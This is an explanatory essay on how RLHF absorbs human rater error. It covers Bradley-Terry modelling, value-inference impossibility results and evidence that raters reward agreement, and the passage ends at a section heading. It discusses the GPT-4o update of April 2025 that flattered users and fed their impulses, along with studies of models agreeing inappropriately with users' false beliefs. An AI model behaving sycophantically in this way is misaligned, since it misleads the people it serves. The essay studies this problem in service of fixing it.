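# Fixing Rater Error in AI Training: Modelling the Rater or Repairing the Ratings

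## How ratings train a model, and why human error is hard to subtract

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. A person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices then steer the model towards the kind of reply people choose. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users of a chatbot. Developers use RLHF where a good result is easier to recognise than to specify. For example, most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a tactful one.

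The method became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and it is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps updating, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside imitation of worked examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. AI-written data has replaced human data in much of this work, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

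Raters make mistakes, and a model trained on their choices learns the mistakes along with the preferences. These mistakes are hard to remove with statistics because a choice alone doesn't show whether the rater wanted what they picked or picked it by mistake.

### From a choice between two replies to a trained model

The classic recipe, as Lambert describes it, has three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect raters' choices and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any reply a single score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its replies score highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

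Suppose a user repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains and asks how to unlock the rest. One reply agrees and offers tips, while another politely corrects the user. A hundred raters compare the two, and 60 choose the reply that agrees. These figures are invented, but experiments have found that real raters often reward agreement. A model trained on such choices gradually becomes sycophantic, which means it endorses a user's claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct or qualify.

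To turn 60 choices in 100 into a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things by paired comparison. Write r_A for the score of the agreeing reply and r_C for the score of the correcting one. The chance that a rater picks the agreeing reply is then

P(A over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_C)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a rater picks the reply with the higher true score. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either reply. As β grows, the rater picks the higher-scoring reply nearly every time, even when the scores differ only slightly. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on learning control tasks from corrupted feedback, describes its version of the parameter as human rationality. Choices alone cannot determine β, because doubling β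 and halving the score difference leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Lambert's version of the formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a single pair, these scores make the formula's probability equal the observed share, so β(r_A − r_C) = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep learning on simulated robots and Atari games, and compared such scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the Elo scale, the agreeing reply would be rated about 70 points higher. A real reward model is a language model converted to output one number, and it learns from all the prompts together. If raters prefer agreeing replies on many prompts, the model can learn to score agreement itself highly,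 including on prompts that no rater saw.

The last step maximises

average reward − (1/η) × distance from the starting model

Here the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and η is the optimisation strength, meaning how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it without restraint will find replies that score well for bad reasons. (Lambert writes the weight on the penalty as β, which has nothing to do with the β that describes raters.)

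This trade-off has an exact solution, which is to multiply the original probability of each reply by exp(η × score) and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply and the raters' β is 1, the odds of agreement after training are 1.5 to the power η. At η = 1 the model agrees 60 per cent of the time, just as often as the raters preferred agreement. Higher values of η amplify the raters' modest preference, so the model agrees 88 per cent of the time at η = 5 and 98 per cent at η = 10.

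### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for a noisy or unreliable labeller. In this model, the rater has the right scores in mind but sometimes picks the wrong option, more often when the scores are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater chooses at random 10 per cent of the time, since people err at some constant rate even when one option is clearly better.

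Both allowances concern random error, which differs from rating to rating and averages out over many ratings. In the brain example, the 10 per cent allowance means that ten of the hundred raters choose at random, giving five votes to each side. The other ninety split 55 to 35, which moves the gap from 0.41 to ln(55/35), about 0.45. Removing the random votes makes the agreeing reply look better, because random errors pull any split towards 50–50 and taking them out increases the majority's share, whichever side the majority is on.

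Chance is not a good explanation either. With 100 raters, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and an evenly divided population would produce 60 or more votes for agreement about 3 times in 100. With 10,000 raters, the standard error falls to half a point. If the share is still near 60 percent, the lean has been measured very precisely, but its cause is still unknown.

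If that lean is a mistake, it is systematic error, which runs the same way across ratings or raters and does not cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues from the Bradley-Terry model that a lean shared by a minority of distressed raters can survive aggregation, even among a large number of ratings, then enter the reward signal and shift the trained model's replies. The argument uses illustrative parameter values, so the size of the effect in practice remains open.

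The lean may also not be a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates noise in the ratings from what it calls preference ambiguity, where no single choice is correct because, for example, one user wants detail and another finds the same answer too long. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparisons of two replies cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more. A hundred raters who each choose agreement 60% of the time will give about the same tally as 60 who always choose it and 40 who never do.

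### Three explanations of the same 60

Perhaps all the raters know that the claim about brains is false, but sixty of them think that a pleasant answer to a harmless question matters more than accuracy, and forty disagree. In that case, nobody has made a mistake, and a model that agrees with the user gives most of the raters what they want.

Alternatively, every rater may want accuracy, but 60 of them believe the myth and choose the agreeing reply because they think it is accurate. A model that served the raters' values would correct the user's false belief, which most of the raters share.

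Suppose instead that all 100 raters want accuracy, but only twenty checked the claim, and those twenty chose the correction. The other eighty skimmed, and three in four of them chose the reply that sounded friendlier and more confident, which again makes 60. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data, with fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Working conditions can make this error likely. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison. That is long enough to judge which of two clips shows a simulated robot moving better, but too short to check a claim in neuroscience.

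The fitted gap is 0.41 in every case. Training on it serves the majority if the raters value comfort, but teaches the model to mislead people who want the truth if the raters share the false belief or did not check. Paying raters to take longer should help if they had not checked, but will do much less if they are already sure. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the same ambiguity in a simple simulated world where agents plan using inaccurate beliefs. When agents may have false beliefs and biases, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

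More informative data can help distinguish the three explanations. For example, researchers could give the raters a reliable fact sheet and ask them again. Raters who wanted comfort should still prefer the agreeing reply, while those who were misinformed or in a hurry should mostly switch.

### Why a complete record of behaviour would not settle it

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had already considered the extreme case of this idea in a post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) dates the post to 2015, though most readers know it from a series on value learning that the researcher Rohin Shah assembled in late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post therefore predates the use of RLHF on language models. Its subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which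 uses a person's behaviour to infer the goals they seem to pursue. Ratings are one kind of behaviour, so the argument applies to them too.

Christiano grants the learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes the usual limits on data and computing power, but he still thought it was wide open. *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah's opening post in the series, explains that the data could include a person's reactions in any simulated environment, even with fake memories of a life up to that point.

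For the raters in the brain example, such a table would cover every variation on the experiment. One rater might pick the agreeing reply at first, pick the correction after reading the fact sheet, and go back to the agreeing reply when the user sounds fragile. The table would include all three choices but wouldn't show which of them were mistakes.

Predicting a rater more accurately does not show which of the rater's choices are errors. A perfectly accurate model reproduces the rater's behaviour, including the mistakes, and in Christiano's words it takes us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the rater, a system needs to know which parts of that behaviour to drop, which is why he calls the error model "the main affair". He was also pessimistic about anyone writing one down. Existing error models mostly added noise to otherwise sensible choices, as Bradley-Terry does,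 whereas real decisions result from many interacting processes. Describing how those decisions depart from the pursuit of fixed goals, he thought, might be no easier than describing human behaviour in full. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* describes the same difficulty, that either a term in the reward or a bias in the planning could explain any particular behaviour, and an impossibility theorem has since made this point exact.

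This proves that some assumption about mistakes is unavoidable, but not that every usable assumption is a bad one. "People choose better after reading a reliable fact sheet" is an assumption about mistakes, and not a reckless one. Christiano allows that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts them for designing a city or setting policy. Many rating tasks look narrow in this sense. In the discussion under his own post, Shah says that a proposal to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go contains a "mistake model" that is better than most and could work, but could still be wrong.

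Steinhardt and Evans worked out what happens when the model of the human is wrong. Their post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was also reprinted in the series, on 9 November 2018. It contrasts drivers of the 1930s with a self-driving car in 2016, so it probably dates from 2016 or soon after.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a companion post by Steinhardt, explains why more data does not fix this. The straight line that best fits points on a curve depends on which part of the curve the points come from, however many there are. The problem is worse when the model has to infer a hidden quantity, such as a rater's values. For example, if shoppers want cold drinks on hot days and the model has no record of the temperature, it may predict purchases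 well but attribute the heat's effect to something else that happened to vary with it.

In the joint post's most detailed example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference models on her behaviour. The first assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she did the work on the final day, the model could explain this only by treating her behaviour as very noisy all along, and its estimate returned to roughly where it began. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards the immediate present that makes people put off things they care about. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Bradley-Terry treats raters much as the first model treats Alice,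 because it can represent their errors only as random noise.

A wrong theory of someone's behaviour can even predict it better than a nearly correct one. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that this person enjoys boring work is right 99 per cent of the time. A theory with the correct goal but a small flaw in how the work leads to it could easily score lower. The correct theory might still win on finer detail, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but reply that simple models of word sequences had beaten models built on grammatical structure at predicting the next word. For the raters, "people like to hear agreement" predicts the 60 very well and might predict the next thousand ratings too. A developer who tested the reward model on fresh ratings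 from the same raters would see no sign of the error.

Steinhardt proposes requiring good predictions across many hypothetical situations, beyond the one that produced the data. The fact sheet is a modest version of this. According to the joint post, this remedy is probably not enough. Its example is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Most people who know something about addiction would still reject the theory, based on knowledge that no record of Bob's choices contains.

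### Two kinds of fix

Developers can correct for rater error in either of two places. One is the step where they infer a rater's values from the ratings. This requires a rater model, an explicit account of how the rater's values, beliefs and biases produce the observed ratings. Developers leave the 60 choices unchanged and use the rater model to work backwards from them to the rater's values.

The shared-belief explanation gives a simple example. Let v be the value that every rater attaches to a reply they think accurate over one they think inaccurate, and let b be the share of raters who believe the myth. Write s for 1 / (1 + exp(−βv)), the chance that a rater picks whichever reply he or she takes to be accurate. Believers take the agreeing reply to be accurate, and the rest take the correction to be, so the share choosing agreement is

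b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

If this equals 0.6 and 70 per cent of raters believe the myth, then s = 0.75 and βv is about 1.1, so raters value accuracy. If only 30 per cent believe it, then s = 0.25 and βv is about −1.1, so raters prefer the reply they think is false, presumably because it is comforting. The ratings are the same in both cases, but changing the assumed share of believers reverses the sign of βv, and the ratings cannot be used to check that share. Statisticians would say that v is not identifiable from these ratings, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it uniquely. The developer has to learn b some other way, for instance by asking the raters what they believe.

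The other approach, signal repair, changes the ratings or the material the model trains on so that it contains less error, without inferring how raters err. In the brain example, a developer could attach an AI-written fact-check to the two replies and collect the hundred choices again. If 85 raters now choose the correction, the developer can train on the new choices without finding out whether the original 60 were misinformed or in a hurry. Other repairs include pooling the raters so that reliable ones count for more, and writing synthetic training examples in which the right verdict on a claim stays the same whoever asserts it.

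That saves work, which explains much of the appeal of repair. But if the raters wanted comfort, the fact-check won't change their choices, and the synthetic examples will train the model against what they want. Steinhardt and Evans mention a premise that would justify many repairs: people who spend more effort on a decision tend to choose more in line with their true values. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people err, and anyone who picks the repair has already accepted it or something like it.

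To judge whether either kind of fix has worked, researchers need a reference answer, a judgement that counts as correct on grounds other than the ratings being corrected. A neuroscience textbook can provide one for the ten per cent myth. When a user shows a chatbot a first novel and hopes to hear that it is good, no textbook can settle the matter, and raters' own choices are most of the evidence available. The test for both approaches is whether a rater model or a repaired signal can recover what people value in cases like that without a correct account of how people err.

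## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and the evidence that raters reward agreement

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

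The raters in this case were ChatGPT's users. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fullest account, says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

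OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the clicks get a share w of the total weight, the honest reply leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The lead disappears when w reaches one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither signal's score for either reply has changed. Because training amplifies small differences in score, a small change in w near one third can have a large effect on the model.

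OpenAI's checks before the launch were mostly positive. The new version did well on standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. But the A/B test measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it drew on the same kind of people, in much the same way, as the new reward signal. It was therefore unlikely to expose an error that the test and the signal shared. OpenAI's expert testers used a different standard, the company's written description of how its models should behave, and some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model on the basis of the positive user results.

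The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

They also differ on the cause. In the Times account, OpenAI's teams traced the problem to one cause, too much weight on the exchanges users had liked. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. If the click signal arrived only in April, something else caused the sycophancy in March. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is less clear about what was new. It describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular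 part of shaping the model and says that this update relied too much on short-term feedback.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would rely more on hands-on testing. In training, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. Most of these measures add other judgements that can overrule users' clicks, without explaining why users click as they do.

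When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that in early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy had fallen 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. Some users complained that the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By the autumn they could choose a "friendly" personality. It is unclear from their complaints whether they missed being flattered or valued a warmth that had nothing wrong with it.

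### What raters reward

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement, their ratings show it, and training passes the preference on. Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 then compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the raters' choices, with the score difference split into named parts:

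r_A − r_B = α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Here φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if neither does. α measures how much raters favour that feature. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 points, which would take an even choice to 56 per cent and corresponds to an α of roughly 0.24. Raters also favoured truthful replies. Since truthfulness was one of the 23 features, the regression partly controls for cases where the user was right, but only as far as GPT-4's labels were accurate. It does little to control for agreement with opinions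 and feelings, which may be neither true nor false.

A separate experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a reply that Sharma and colleagues had optimised to agree convincingly. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers weren't the users being flattered, so their mistakes probably came from being unable to tell which reply was right rather than from a wish for comfort. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, also preferred the sycophantic reply for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions.

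Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments in which the rater was the person being flattered, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Those in the third experiment also trusted the approving model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

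The approving chatbot also left people about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right in the conflict, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends, than the disapproving one did. A rating collected at that point comes from someone whose judgement the reply has already shifted. A rater model that treats a person's beliefs as fixed before they read the reply would not account for this.

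The two chatbots in the live chat differed more sharply than most responses that raters compare. According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so blanket condemnation must often have been unfair, and some participants may have been right to rate it lower. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they could not separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of unfair criticism.

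Raters' preference for agreement looks milder in ordinary preference data. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng and several of the same colleagues, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A reply can be gentle in these ways and still correct the user.

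### Separating warranted agreement from flattery

An assistant should agree with a user who says something true, so a measure that counts all agreement as sycophancy will find a lot of it even in good ratings. Researchers at Meta tried to fix this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They used an AI grader to identify the claims a user made, label each one as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched that of the majority of three human labellers in 92 per cent of 299 test examples.

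They applied it to 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare models on an open website. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The agreeability gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

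| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Agreeability gap** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
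| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is a reasonable dislike of unwarranted criticism. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of two replies challenged the user without good reason, voters chose the other about 74 per cent of the time.

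The word "weak" could mislead here, because ties make the gaps small, yet a reward model learns almost nothing about agreement from two equally agreeable replies. With ties excluded, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply 59 per cent of the time, close to the invented 60 per cent in the brain example. Raters in Community Alignment did so 52 per cent of the time. When exactly one reply agreed inappropriately, raters chose it in 58 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. The replies also differed in other ways, such as fluency, so these figures don't isolate the effect of agreement. But training a model on the choices in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena would still push it towards inappropriate agreement.

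The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, such as the claim that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two groups may have understood their task differently. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can simply pick the reply they like, whereas annotators in a study of values may think harder about which reply is right. But the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The figures for individual kinds of claim are also less precise than the totals. Some may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 7 or 8 points. An error of that size could explain the 2.3-point gap, but not the 23.4-point one.

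Raters' preference for agreement also varied with the user's attitude and the stakes. In Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement by 18.8 points on contested claims when the user seemed closed to disagreement, but favoured the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points on invalid claims when the user invited criticism. Higher stakes raised the preference for agreement from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, so no single figure would describe both datasets.

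### Agreement that does not come from the ratings

Sycophancy can also enter a model before anyone has rated its replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, covering factual answers, opinions and personal advice. After learning to imitate worked examples, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came later, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

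This is good evidence that collecting better ratings would not have been enough for these models. Raters' tastes may still have influenced them indirectly, because leading AI models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the worked examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began and became more so in some ways during it.

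The wording of an AI judge's instructions can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a Claude model to write scoring rubrics for them. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on rubrics that emphasised a value and others on rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time and the second 36.93 per cent. The gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, and the first group's rate was now higher for all 20 values.

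The researchers chose those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Emphasising a value added only about 2 points compared with a neutral rubric. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy without any human rater choosing a flattering reply, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

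The largest effect in the Meta study came from user profiles given to the models after training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase was not caused simply by including a profile. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.42 points.

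The profiles were synthetic and stated people's views more plainly than real users do, which probably exaggerates the effect. The models had the same weights with and without the profile, so a difference in ratings cannot explain the change, although earlier training may have made the models susceptible to the profile's influence. The result is also relevant to OpenAI's suspicion that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations.

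### What a correction would have to target

The simplest correction would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every reply that agrees with the user. On the Meta figures, that would penalise a model as much for confirming a true belief as for confirming a false one. It would also penalise agreement a second time in the parts of Community Alignment where raters had already marked it down. A better penalty would apply only when the user is wrong, which requires a reference answer for each claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their scoring does not cover questions of advice, taste or values where no reference answer exists.

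They recommend using broader pools of raters, and reweighting the data so that pressure to agree does not build up where users need correcting. This is signal repair, and it introduces new errors because someone has to decide which users need correcting. When three AI graders assessed the same replies from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, one flagged 42 per cent of them for inappropriate agreement and another only 31 per cent. A developer who reweights the data using such labels replaces some of the raters' errors with the grader's.

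A rater model faces a related difficulty. If its developer estimates the raters' lean towards agreement from Chatbot Arena and applies it to Community Alignment, the model will correct for an error that those annotators mostly did not make. It would need to represent what the raters were asked to do and how the user had framed the request, as well as what the raters believed. If the developer estimates the lean from a finished chatbot's behaviour, they will blame the raters for flattery that the chatbot learned from worked examples or from an AI judge's rubric. Even accurate ratings might not help a chatbot that has been given a profile of its user, unless raters had also judged replies written with access to such profiles.

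## Inferring values and errors together from behaviour

The most ambitious rater model would need no prior theory of how people err. A learning system would infer both what people value and where they go wrong from a large record of their choices. It would learn each group's errors from that group's own choices, so developers would avoid applying a bias measured in Chatbot Arena to annotators who do not share it. Most research on the idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, so the data are usually game moves or driving decisions rather than ratings.

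### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R assigns a number to every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The behaviour itself, written π, is the action the person takes in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if

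p(R) = π

Like Christiano in his "easy" goal inference problem, they assume the observer knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any R we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so confusing R with 2R does no harm. An observer may also be unable to choose between two reward functions because the person has never faced a situation where the two would lead to different actions. Watching the person in enough environments resolves this if they always act optimally, but no number of environments is enough if they may err in unknown ways. Drawing on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an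 AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, so one might expect this preference to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann found that it does not. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. Three strange explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to a rater, they are:

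| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed choices whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and chooses by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each choice the rater makes, 0 for the rest | Wants exactly what they choose and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each choice the rater makes, 0 for the rest | Wants to avoid every choice they make and always errs |

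Any compatible explanation contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, since running p on R gives π. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a description of π. Each of the three in the table consists of π plus a few fixed lines of code, so for some small constant c,

length of the strange explanation ≤ length of the simplest explanation + c

Preferring the simplest explanation of a rater's behaviour cannot even determine whether a reward is positive or negative. One sensible explanation is that the rater wants accuracy and usually recognises it. Another reverses the sign of the reward and adds a line to the planner that reverses it back before acting. This second program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but it implies that the rater wants to avoid accuracy and usually fails.

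A reasonable explanation probably also needs extra information, because it has to specify where behaviour departs from what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give anchoring as an example, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to specify the size of every such effect. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so if the reasonable explanation needed 100 more bits, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

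This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. If people's behaviour comes from pursuing goals by fallible means, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain those goals. The reasonable explanation would then be as simple as the strange ones. But equal simplicity gives no reason to choose it, and its sign-reversed version would be just as simple.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex. They expect strange explanations to remain under either change.

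### Which assumptions are defensible

People infer each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they tend to agree. When a colleague misses a deadline, most of us conclude that they misjudged the work, not that they wanted to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. We cannot learn these from observed behaviour alone, but a small number of them might be enough for us to infer the rest from data. This is the main reply to the theorem, and it makes the choice of assumptions the central problem.

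Some strong assumptions work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices over time. Both fields usually assume that people maximise their expected reward, though their choices look partly random to an observer. Even under this assumption, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Yet a Google Maps project used this approach to learn a model of route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers usually know where they want to go and soon find out if a route is slow. A rater who approves a false answer may never find out, so it is much less safe to assume that raters' choices maximise their expected reward.

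Another kind of assumption is about what happens inside the person. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Her hand loses only to one unlikely combination of cards, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer who could see whether Alice was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which goal she had. To do this with a real person, the observer would need to know which processes in the brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

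### An attempt to learn the biases from data

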